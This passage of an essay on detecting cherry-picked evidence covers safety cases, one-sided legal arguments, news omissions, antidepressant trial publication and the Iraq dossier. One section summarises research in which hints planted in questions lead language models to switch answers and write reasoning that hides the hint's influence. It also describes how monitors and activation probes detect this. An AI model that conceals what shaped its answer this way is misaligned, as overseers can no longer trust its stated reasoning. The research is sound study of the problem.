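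They tried the idea on a train control system's safety case, which had 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. They attached details to each piece of evidence, such as who had produced and approved it and when, and wrote a program to search for suspicious patterns. The program found that Jane Green (a made-up name) had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. When the program treated her approvals as doubtful, its measure of confidence in the main claim fell by 68%.

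A smaller example of theirs shows how this happens. Two pieces of evidence support the claim that an algorithm is correct. Engineers are 50% confident in a mathematical proof that would settle the matter if it is right. They are 90% confident in some test results, but give these only 17% weight because no amount of testing can cover every situation. If nothing else supports the claim, the combined confidence is

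$$1 - (1 - 0.5 \times 1)(1 - 0.9 \times 0.17) \approx 0.58$$

Suppose one person checked both the proof and the tests, and a reviewer discovers she was careless and halves his confidence in each. The result drops to 31%. The diagram showed the proof and the tests as separate supports, but both depended on her care. Similarly, a historian's twenty errors may amount to four independent ones.

The confidence figures are estimates, and Hobbs and colleagues treat them as starting points for comparison. A fast approval may also be innocent, because the approver may have read earlier drafts or only had to confirm that others had followed the right procedure. A reviewer can use the pattern to decide where to look, but it is much better at exposing careless checking, such as QinetiQ's approval of reports it hadn't read, than at showing that someone chose the evidence to suit a conclusion.

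### Counter-evidence that arrives later

Some counter-evidence doesn't exist yet when a safety case is written. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has handled traffic lights correctly for many hours in the United States and Europe. Its developers may have good reason to be confident until the car reaches Québec, where some traffic lights are horizontal and have square lamps, or ends up behind a lorry carrying traffic lights. Systems that learn from examples are especially prone to this problem because they will meet situations that were not in their training data. A reader might be wrong to blame the developers for omitting Québec's lights, since they might never have heard of them.

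For this reason, Hawkins wants developers to decide in advance what evidence from the system in use would count against their case, and to monitor for it. When such evidence appears, they may have to restrict the system or stop using it while they work out what it means.

A safety case remains in use for years, so the evidence can actually change while its authors are still responsible for the conclusion. This gives an observer an unusual opportunity to see how they respond. If they revise the case or ground the aircraft, their conclusion was open to evidence at least by then. The duct that ruptured on XV227 in November 2004, almost two years before XV230 caught fire, gave observers such an opportunity.

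## Whether readers and machines notice selection

Readers can fail to act on signs of selection in a document, just as the people responsible for the Nimrod failed to act on the warning from XV227. A reader may never think about the missing evidence, or may think about it but allow too little for it. A simple reminder would help in the first case, but in the second the reader needs a better way to judge what the author left out.

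### Hearing one side of a lawsuit

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested people who knew they were hearing only one side, using materials based on real legal cases. In one case, union representative David Thornton visited a drugstore to talk to employees on the shop floor, as he had done for three years. The manager told him he would be arrested unless he left or met them in a back room during their breaks. Thornton refused, the police handcuffed him, and he later sued for false arrest. His side argued that the store had changed its practice to intimidate him. The store argued that its contract with the union gave the manager the right to insist.

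All participants read the same neutral summary of the facts. Some then read one side's arguments, while others read both sides' arguments and voted as "jurors". Those who had read only one side had to predict how many of 20 jurors would vote for the plaintiff. They were reminded repeatedly in the instructions that the jurors had seen more than they had. Neither side's arguments contained new facts, so a reader could have guessed most of what the other side would say.

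In the first experiment, 137 students considered six cases. On average, those who had read the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who had read the defendant's arguments predicted 9.5. In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments in two of the cases, and the gap grew from 2.8 votes to 4.9.

A strong argument suggests a strong case, so hearing one side can reasonably change a prediction about a particular case. But both groups were predicting the same votes, and over many cases, people who hear only plaintiffs have no good reason to expect more votes for plaintiffs than people who hear only defendants do. With only six cases, part of the gap could be reasonable if the arguments on both sides were better than readers had expected.

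The one-sided readers were also slightly too confident. Brenner and colleagues asked everyone for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. The one-sided readers' ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide, narrower than the 11.1 averaged by the jurors, who knew more. The likely reason is that one side's arguments don't contradict each other, and people tend to trust consistent information, even though evidence that agrees too well should sometimes make them suspicious. The bias was largest when the jurors were almost evenly divided, which is also when a one-sided document is most able to change a verdict.

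The last experiment tested a remedy. Half of 149 students first answered an extra question about whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the two sides' readers was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. On average, the students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so they had not been dismissing the other side's arguments as weak. They seem not to have thought much about the other side until asked, even though the instructions had told them it existed. The remaining gap could come from people who thought about the other side but corrected too little, or from people who answered the question without thinking.

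The participants were students earning course credit, and no side was hiding a fact. A real brief may omit a fact that readers could not guess from the rest, which would probably make the error worse.

### Numbers that never appear on the screen

If readers correct for half of the missing evidence on average, each may be correcting halfway, or half may be correcting fully and the rest not at all. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) used a laboratory task that could distinguish these two cases.

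Participants in an experiment estimated the average of six numbers and were paid for accuracy. A computer drew each number from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, all equally likely. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if needed to show at least three. Participants knew all of this and had to answer questions about the rule correctly before starting. A reader of a history, by contrast, almost never knows both the size of the evidence pool and the selection rule.

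In one round the first number was 150, which pointed to a high average. The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110 to anyone who guessed high. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so they would be 70 on average, and the best estimate was

$$\frac{150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70}{6} = 110$$

Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The 74 participants who faced this selection gave an average answer of about 119. A control group of 38 saw a 70 in place of each missing number, so they had the same information, and their average answer was 110.

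Few individuals consistently made the correction of about half that the figure of 119 suggests. Enke scored each person from 0, for correcting fully, to 1, for ignoring the missing numbers. Among those who followed an identifiable pattern in at least three of the eight rounds, 87% scored exactly 0 or 1. The others, nearly half of all participants, were too inconsistent to classify. Their answers were typically a little over a third of the way from the correct estimate to the visible average, so some of them may have noticed the problem and corrected too little.

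Two further versions of the task suggest why so many people ignored the missing numbers. In one, the computer randomly chose four of the eight numbers to show. Participants didn't have to correct for selection. They only had to remember that the four hidden numbers would average 100, so someone who saw four numbers averaging 120 should have answered 110. Many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see, so difficulty in reasoning about selection can't fully explain the mistake.

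In the other, Enke varied how awkward the visible numbers were. Whenever a participant had guessed high, every missing number was a 70, so the correction was equally easy for everybody. Some participants saw only 130s on the high side, while others saw numbers like 104, 128 and 148. Those with the awkward numbers ignored the missing 70s more, by 0.2 to 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. They also took longer, so they weren't simply making less effort. Enke argues that the arithmetic used up attention they could have given to the missing numbers. If the same thing happens with documents, a reviewer checking hundreds of pages of test results may be less likely to ask which tests are absent.

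An on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers roughly halved people's neglect of them. Feedback did not help. People who did six practice rounds and then learned the correct answers made the same mistake as everyone else.

This seems to conflict with the stick game described earlier, in which most participants treated a weak best stick as a bad sign. But Barnett and colleagues had first asked those participants which stick a contestant would show first. Like the extra question about the other side's arguments, that question may have made people think about selection before they judged the evidence.

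### Trusting silence

Enke's computer followed a fixed rule and had nothing to gain, whereas the grain merchant stayed silent for his own benefit. In theory, he gains little by this if the judge is sceptical. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this kind of situation with a simple game in which one player has private information and decides whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

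If every merchant has a certificate, the grain of those who stay silent will be only 15% sound on average. A judge who takes a merchant's silence to mean that 30% of his grain is sound treats the silence as bad news but still overestimates the grain's quality. Jin and colleagues found that the informed players correctly predicted, on average, how the others would respond, so they could tell how much it was safe to hide.

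Repeated feedback didn't help in Enke's game, but it may help in this one because players learn directly how bad the hidden news tends to be. Readers of real documents seldom get such feedback. For example, a judge who decides a case without seeing a withheld document usually never learns what was in it.

Brenner et al. and Enke told their participants about the selection, so their results don't show how often readers notice it unaided. But people who overlook selection after being told about it are unlikely to be good at spotting it when nobody mentions it.

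### Searching other reports for the missing sentence

A computer program can check for missing evidence every time, as long as it has somewhere to look. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Detecting Cherry-picking in News Coverage Using Large Language Models*, built a system called Cherry that compares news reports of the same event. It collects the sentences from all the reports, estimates which ones are important to the event, and checks whether each important sentence, or another with the same meaning, appears in the report under examination. The output for that report is

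$$\text{missing} = \text{important sentences from all reports} - \text{sentences in this report}$$

If the system has only one report, every sentence available to it is already in that report, so the subtraction leaves nothing, however selective the reporter was.

To train the system, the team gathered articles that 41 news outlets published between December 2019 and January 2021, and chose 82 controversial events, such as the attack on the US Capitol. One faculty member and nine students from their laboratory read neutral coverage of each event and rated how important other sentences were to it. The dataset has 3,346 examples, and the raters called about 64% of them very important. The table shows how often two kinds of language model, BERT and Longformer, agreed with the raters about whether a sentence was very important. The lengths are in tokens (words or pieces of words) and include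 both the sentence and the outside coverage.

| Model | What it could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | The sentence alone | 61.9% |
| BERT | The sentence and a little Reuters coverage (128 tokens) | 78.9% |
| BERT | The sentence and more Reuters coverage (512 tokens) | 83.6% |
| Longformer, large version | The sentence and Reuters coverage (512 tokens) | 89.7% |

Without outside coverage, BERT did no better than a program that labels every sentence very important, which would be right about 64% of the time if the test examples resembled the whole dataset. Part of the improvement from adding coverage is unsurprising, because the raters had read neutral coverage before judging the sentences, and a model given such coverage has some of the same information. But the system needs that information, because whether a fact matters depends on what else happened, which a sentence on its own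 seldom shows.

Jaradat, Zhang and Li extended the method in *Filling the Blanks*, a paper for a 2026 conference. They found that a combined summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning report worked about as well as neutral coverage. They also tested larger language models such as GPT-4o, which did best after seeing ten worked examples. A newer model might not need any supplied coverage if its training data covered the event, but it would still be relying on outside material.

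A system that is about 90% accurate can still wrongly flag many omissions as important. Suppose a report omits 100 sentences that appear elsewhere, 20 of them important, and the system correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It will flag 18 important omissions and 8 unimportant ones, so nearly a third of its flags will be wrong.

Even a correct flag shows only that an important sentence is missing. Reporters leave things out because of space, deadlines or ignorance, and Cherry's basic score doesn't measure whether the omissions favour one side. In one example from *Filling the Blanks*, about President Trump's plan to attend the economic forum at Davos, Reuters and the right-leaning Newsmax mentioned that he had attended the year before, and the left-leaning CNBC did not. The paper presents this as cherry-picking, but it is hard to see whom the omission helped. Newsmax had also published the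 same text as Reuters, so the sentence's appearance in both is no better evidence of its importance than its appearance in one.

Jaradat and colleagues compared their scores with two websites' ratings of each outlet's political bias, using 2,453 further events. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Outlets rated left-leaning omitted an average of 15.1 important statements, compared with 8.9 for right-leaning outlets and 8.4 for those in the centre. These averages come from only six left-leaning outlets, seven right-leaning ones and two in the centre. The websites also count loaded wording and other kinds of bias, so a weak correlation is not a serious failure, but it gives little reason to treat an outlet's score as a measure of its partisanship.

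The team also tried to correct biased reports by adding the missing statements. This raised the reports' average similarity to neutral coverage from 0.619 to 0.695 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. But the system had learned what was important partly from neutral coverage, so its additions were always likely to increase that similarity. Nine people who read 30 of the corrected reports judged, on average, that the additions had improved the balance somewhat.

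The comparison fails completely if every outlet leaves out the same fact, as the Green newspapers might in Davis's imaginary city, because the system then has no report that includes it. A legal brief could be compared with the opponent's brief, but there might be nothing to compare with a safety case for a new aircraft.

### Planting an answer in a language model

Researchers can give a language model the same question twice and change one thing to see whether it reaches a different conclusion, whereas nobody can make Irving write *Hitler's War* again without his political beliefs. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used this method in *Catching rationalization in the act* to study models that write out their reasoning before answering.

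The questions were multiple-choice and covered general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once more for each possible answer, with a hint pointing to that answer. Some hints said an expert favoured the answer, some made it look as if the model had already given it, and others put it in a hidden-looking label beside the question.

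| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| B | B | Aligned |
| A | A | Resistant |

Someone who sees only the hinted run can recognise the resistant case, because the answer doesn't match the hint. The motivated and aligned cases both end in B, and the written reasoning in both may defend B without mentioning the hint. These two cases are like the sheets of paper written by the arguer and the inquirer, except that the researchers know which is which.

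The hint acts much like the fee from box B's owner. A motivated label shows that the hint changed the answer, but not that the conclusion was fixed, because the model might still have dropped B if its reasoning had exposed a serious problem. Following an expert's suggestion can also be sensible. The fault is in presenting the answer as if the suggestion had played no part. Any text added to a question might change an answer by accident, but the models rarely switched to an option the hint hadn't named, so accidents probably explain few of the motivated cases.

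Mirtaheri and Belkin compared two ways of detecting these cases. In the first, they used another language model, GPT-5-nano, as a monitor. It read the question, hint, reasoning and answer, and scored how likely it was that the hint had changed the answer. In the second, they trained *probes*, small programs that look for patterns in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained the probes on examples labeled using the paired runs.

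They measured both methods by *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen motivated case a higher score than a randomly chosen aligned case, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, if a detector scores two motivated cases at 0.9 and 0.4 and two aligned cases at 0.6 and 0.2, the motivated case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. The 73% calculated earlier for telling prosecution experts from defence experts by their scores is also an AUC.

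If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 75% would catch only about 37% of the motivated cases with its threshold set to hold false alarms to 10%. Motivated cases would then be about 3.7 times as likely to be flagged as others, so a flag could justify a closer look but not an accusation.

Probes on activations from before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as the monitor that read all of it. Probes on activations from after the reasoning was complete did better than the monitor, clearly for two of the models and by a smaller margin for the third. In a separate test, the researchers used the early probes to distinguish motivated cases from all the others, including the resistant ones, and the AUC ranged from 65% to 82%.

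The early result suggests that the model's answer may be fixed before it writes a justification, as the arguer's was. But a probe might instead be detecting that the model's answer is uncertain, or that the hint differs from the answer the model was already likely to give, and either would make a switch easier to predict. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes rely on or whether those features cause the behaviour. They could also recover the hinted option from the activations when the model had given a different answer, so the presence of a hint inside the model does not show that the hint determined the answer.

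### Why the probes don't set a limit for readers

The experiment doesn't show that the evidence is in the activations but missing from the text. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), as was the monitor. The probes had learned from many labelled examples of the same model, question set and type of hint, while the monitor had only a description of the hint and scoring instructions. A careful reader with some training might have done better than the monitor.

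For two of the three types of hint, the researchers also excluded every case in which the reasoning contained a word such as "hint" or "expert". This was reasonable, since they wanted to study reasoning that hid the influence, but it removed the cases that would be easiest for a reader to detect. The monitor's performance on the remaining cases therefore doesn't show how often written reasoning reveals that an answer was motivated.

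A model's activations at the end of its reasoning depend entirely on its fixed internal settings and the text it has processed, including the question, the hint and its own written reasoning. Someone with that text and a copy of the model could calculate the same activations and apply the same probe. The monitor had the text but not the model, so its weaker result shows only how much one small reader extracted from the text. A reader with more knowledge of the model that wrote the reasoning could extract more.

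Multiple-choice questions also differ from the documents people usually worry about, such as histories and safety cases. A model answering an algebra question can give bad reasons for its answer, but it has no body of evidence to select from, and the monitor can see the whole problem. The reader of a history or safety case may not have the evidence that was left out, which could make selection harder to detect than it was here. But a long document gives its author many more chances to make revealing mistakes.

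A stronger monitor could use such mistakes even in the multiple-choice test. Suppose the correct answer to an algebra problem is A, the hint points to B, and the model makes an arithmetic slip that happens to lead to B. A monitor that can solve the problem could detect the slip in a calculation that looks plausible to a weaker one. Over many problems, it could also check whether the errors converge on the hinted answers. A fairer test of what the text reveals would give the transcripts to such a monitor, or to a program trained on the same labelled examples as the probes but using only the text.

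## What review procedures can reveal

The monitor in the hint experiment could read only the text, while the researchers could also run the model again without the hint. Document reviewers also differ in what they can check. Some have only the finished document. Others can open the sources it cites, examine all the evidence the author had, compare the document with earlier plans and drafts, or collect new evidence. More access usually takes more work, and it exposes kinds of selection that a reviewer would otherwise miss.

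### Reading only the document

A reviewer who has only the document can check whether the author considered other explanations and judged evidence on both sides by the same standard. This takes a few hours and requires no permission.

British intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war had both faults. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons programmes, but investigators found no significant stocks after the invasion. In 2004 a committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the assessments. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, from the Iraq Inquiry, a later official investigation of the war, quotes the Butler committee's finding that doubtful inferences tended to favour the existence of banned weapons. Butler's committee thought the chemical and biological assessments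 considered alternative hypotheses less fully than the nuclear ones did. The Inquiry also quotes the committee's comment that the chemical and biological assessments used a different "burden of proof" in testing Iraq's own declarations.

A reader could look for such faults without secret files. Iraq deceived United Nations weapons inspectors. A government with hidden weapons would do that, but so might one that had destroyed its weapons and wanted to conceal plans to make more. A reader could notice, for example, that an assessment mentions only the first explanation.

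Neither fault shows that the conclusion was fixed in advance, because someone who had not already decided might have leaned the same way. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had misled inspectors for years, so analysts had some reason to distrust its declarations. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) also had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes, so most of its reports relied on inference.

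An advocate can prepare for this kind of review by adding a page that discusses only weak alternatives. He can also hide a double standard by never mentioning the documents he rejected. Irving's critics could compare his treatment of the Schlegelberger note with his treatment of the Auschwitz letter only because he had given his opinion of both.

### Checking a random sample of citations

A reviewer who can open the cited sources can catch misquotation and slanted description. She should choose the citations at random. Hexter checked the passages where he expected Hill to go wrong, so his examples couldn't show how often Hill went wrong. If a reviewer numbers every citation and lets a computer pick thirty, her suspicions can't affect which ones she checks.

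She also needs to know how many errors to expect from an ordinary author. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 claims in the medical literature against the sources cited for them. They estimated that 16.9% of the claims misrepresented the source in some way and 8.0% did so seriously. In one minor error, an article referred to 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, an article claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact immediate memory span, but its sources didn't mention the syndrome.

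Ten years earlier, the same researchers had published higher estimates in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), with a total of 25.4% and serious errors at 11.9%. Authors don't seem to have become more careful since, because applying the newer method to the older studies gives a total of 17.0%. Error rates also vary so much that Baethge and Jergas calculate a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

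At the average rates, a reviewer who checks thirty citations should expect about five errors, two or three of them serious. The chance of finding at least one serious error is

$$1 - 0.92^{30} \approx 0.92$$

One serious misquotation is therefore very weak evidence that the author is an advocate. The direction of the errors may be more useful, but authors mostly cite sources to support their claims, so careless errors will often exaggerate that support. If each error independently has an 80% chance of favouring the author's claim, five errors will all favour it 33% of the time, compared with 3% if the chance is 50%.

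At half an hour per source, checking thirty citations would take about two working days. Baethge and Jergas recommend that editors, reviewers and readers do spot checks, but note that their study doesn't cover selective citation. An advocate who expects a spot check can quote everything accurately and still leave out whatever doesn't suit him, or cite sources that already leave it out.

### Counting what the author left out

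To count omissions, a reviewer needs a list of the evidence, one that the author couldn't shorten to suit the conclusion. Such a list sometimes exists in medicine. A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must register the trials it intends to rely on, specify in advance how it will analyse them, and then report the results, and it can't remove a trial from the FDA's list if the drug fails.

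*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared this list with what medical journals had published. It covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. The FDA had classed some trials as positive and others as negative, and the researchers called those in between questionable.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
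|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Someone who read all the journal articles would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) positive. On the FDA's list, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive.

Eleven of the articles presented a questionable or negative trial as a success. Nine omitted the disappointing result for the outcome the trial was set up to measure, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result. A textbook author could have cited all eleven accurately and passed any spot check. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which examined a larger set of 105 trials, says that without the FDA's reviews, nobody could have known that ten of the apparently positive trials were not positive when analysed as planned.

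The published articles overstated the drugs' average benefit over a placebo, putting it at 0.41 standard deviations, about a third more than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. But each drug still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials.

According to Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. He imagined a worst case in which journals print the 5% of studies that succeed by luck, while the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers.

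A common way to check whether trials are missing from the journals is the funnel plot, which charts each trial's result against its size. If small trials with poor results are missing, the remaining small trials will usually show larger benefits than the big ones. Although antidepressant trials were missing from the journals, *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports no such pattern in funnel plots of the published data for any of the 12 drugs.

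A rough version of the test for too many successes does better. The median published trial had 153 patients. If it split them equally between drug and placebo, and the benefit was 0.41, it had about 72% power. At that power, about 37 of the 51 published trials should have succeeded, and the chance of 48 or more succeeding would be less than 1 in 10,000. A suspicious reader could have concluded that something was missing, but could not have told which trials were missing or what they had found. With the FDA's figure of 0.31, the power falls to 48%, close to the success rate the FDA saw.

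Even with the full list, Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had not submitted the negative trials or journals had rejected them. The list was also hard to get. For the eight older drugs, the researchers used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They also wrote to the companies about trials they couldn't find in print.

A company that expects such a comparison can publish a failed trial where few people will notice it. *Selective Publication* counted only articles about single trials, so it treated a trial as unpublished if it appeared only in an article that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* searched those combined articles for 105 trials. According to the summary in *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, 41.1% of the negative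 trials appeared in combined articles, while 96.3% of the positive ones had their own article. A company could truthfully say that it had published a trial, although most doctors would never see the result separately.

Reporting has improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journal articles matched the FDA's conclusions for all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). New rules in 2005 and 2007 required companies to register trials publicly and report results, which may have helped, though 30 trials are too few to be sure.

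One of the four drugs, vilazodone, shows how much a reader can still miss. Journals published two trials of it, both successful, but the FDA had records of seven, and the other five had all failed. Most of the failed trials tested doses other than the 40 milligrams used in the successful ones, so the company could argue that they were not very relevant. A doctor who knew only about the published trials couldn't judge that argument, because they wouldn't know the failed trials existed.

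### The dossier and the assessments behind it

In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on secret assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee. Lord Butler's committee could later compare the dossier with those assessments.

It found that officials had worked hard to keep every statement in the dossier within the JIC's judgements, according to the conclusions reprinted in Fox News' *Raw Data*. But the dossier left out the warnings about how little intelligence lay behind some of those judgements. Passages quoted by the Iraq Inquiry show, for example, that the JIC was unsure how much Iraq had of the chemicals needed to make sarin and VX, and therefore how much of these nerve agents it could produce. The dossier did not state this explicitly, or mention that the JIC lacked intelligence on where Iraq's chemical and biological production sites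 were.

A reviewer who checked each sentence of the dossier against the assessments would have found little wrong. To find the missing warnings, she would have had to start with the assessments and look for each warning in the dossier. The same is true of trials. Turner and colleagues started with the FDA's list and then searched the journals for each trial on it.

According to BASIC (2018), the committee found no deliberate attempt by the government to mislead. Salon's *The devil's in the detail* (2004) argued that the body of the committee's report pointed to a different conclusion. The comparison alone can't settle this, because it shows which warnings the writers dropped but not why. The dossier's claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order did raise questions about motive. PBS (2004) reports that Butler's committee thought the claim unclear and mentioned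 a suspicion that it was included because it was eye-catching.

Comparing the dossier with the assessments also couldn't expose faults in the assessments. To find those, Butler's committee had to go back to the intelligence reports, which some of the government's own experts hadn't been able to do. The Iraq Inquiry describes a report that reached the JIC in September 2002 and did much to convince it that Iraq was producing chemical weapons. SIS wanted to protect a new source, so it let very few people read the report, and experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff did not see it. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the chain of sources.

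A review like this is rare and takes a lot of resources. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) lists the five members of Butler's committee, which also needed a government willing to open secret files. One later reform gives readers some of the benefit with much less effort. The Iraq Inquiry heard that the front page of every JIC assessment now carries a box setting out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. The JIC decides what goes in the box, so readers still have to trust its account of its own gaps.

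### Comparing the plan with the result

Records of how an author worked can show when evidence disappeared and who asked for the change. Lord Hutton's 2003 inquiry into the death of a government weapons expert examined how officials had drafted the Iraq dossier. The prime minister's press staff had suggested changes to its wording. The British Academy notes that Hutton thought these suggestions might have "subconsciously influenced" John Scarlett, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee. Hutton knew who had suggested each change, but he could only guess at the effect on Scarlett.

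In *preregistration*, researchers deposit a dated plan before they see the data, stating what they expect and how they will test it. A reader can then compare the plan with the published article and look for missing or new tests. In a *registered report*, the researchers also send the plan to a journal, which reviews it and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The researchers then have much less reason to hide a failure, because it won't prevent publication.

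In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles chosen at random. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

Suppose that ordinary studies really succeed 44% of the time too, and that every success reaches print. If a fraction *f* of the failures is also published, then

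$$\frac{0.44}{0.44 + 0.56f} = 0.96$$

This gives *f* ≈ 0.033, so only about one failure in 30 would reach print. The true figure may be higher, because researchers can turn a failure into a success by changing the analysis. The two groups of studies also may not be comparable, because researchers might choose registered reports for riskier ideas or to repeat an experiment whose result they doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider several explanations and suggest only that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both are a plausible factor.

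Preregistration takes little extra work if the researchers would have made a plan anyway, but a registered report makes them wait for reviewers before they can collect data. A dishonest researcher can run the study first and register it afterwards. A vague plan is easier to excuse, but it also lets the researcher choose which result to report. If the plan is to see whether a drug "improves wellbeing" and the researcher measures wellbeing in five independent ways, a useless drug has a 23% chance of passing at least one test at the 5% level. Somebody also has to compare the plan with the article. Journals printed the eleven misleading antidepressant articles even though the articles departed from plans that the FDA had on file.

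A plan also can't show why the author chose those tests and not harder ones. The maker of an insulin pump could preregister ten tests it is sure the pump will pass, run exactly those ten and report every result. A plan is even less useful for a historian who has already read the archive, though she could record which boxes she intends to open next.

### Asking someone to argue the opposite

If the author never looked for evidence against the conclusion, it won't be in the sources, the files or the plan. A reviewer may have to look for it herself or pay a rival team to argue the opposite case, as BlackBerry QNX did when it told its engineers to argue that their operating system was unsafe. Organisations often take the cheaper option of appointing a devil's advocate, a colleague who argues against the group's view whether or not she agrees with it.

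The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and read scripted arguments presented as other people's. Two of these people seemed to agree with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some sessions, a person called B argued that it should be high. Some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases.

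Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and those who had heard a devil's advocate seemed mostly to think of further support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed this up by counting and rating the solutions people proposed. A real dissenter again did more good than a devil's advocate, whether or not participants knew what the devil's advocate really believed. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is only playing a role.

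Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied how groups search for evidence by having 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, choose between alternatives. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports a study of 135 groups in which each member received different information about four job candidates. A group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever identified the best candidate, while groups that began by disagreeing did better.

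Assigned critics can still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. But a devil's advocate may also slow a group down. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans based on opposing assumptions. Across 25 groups, those with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

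These experiments suggest choosing a rival team from people who already doubt the conclusion. But the rivals may also have settled on their conclusion in advance, so the reviewer should check their sources and let the original authors reply. An organisation that doesn't want a serious challenge can appoint mild critics, give them only a week, or not call on them at all. The Iraq Inquiry quotes a finding that intelligence analysts were so sure Iraq had weapons programmes that "formal mechanisms established to challenge assumptions" went unused.

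Intelligence agencies also teach analysts to argue several sides themselves, using a method called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop her from collecting support for a favourite.

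Her table may still mislead her, because it leaves out how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Suppose 1 machine in 100 is faulty, and an alarm sounds for 90% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones. When the alarm sounds, the analyst marks it as evidence against "the machine is sound" and prefers "the machine is faulty". But the probability of a fault is only

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.083$$

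Dhami et al. (2019) argue that the method departs from the laws of probability in cases like this. They also note that it is popular with American and British agencies even though it has had little testing.

Existing tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses are discouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and the evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that analysts trained in the method were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues. By contrast, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across several analysts, cut the average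 error by 61%.

These studies tested whether the method improves an analyst's judgement, not whether it helps a reviewer. A completed table might still help a reviewer because it shows which alternatives the analyst considered and how she treated each piece of evidence, though it can't show the rows she left out.

### Twelve tests and nine results

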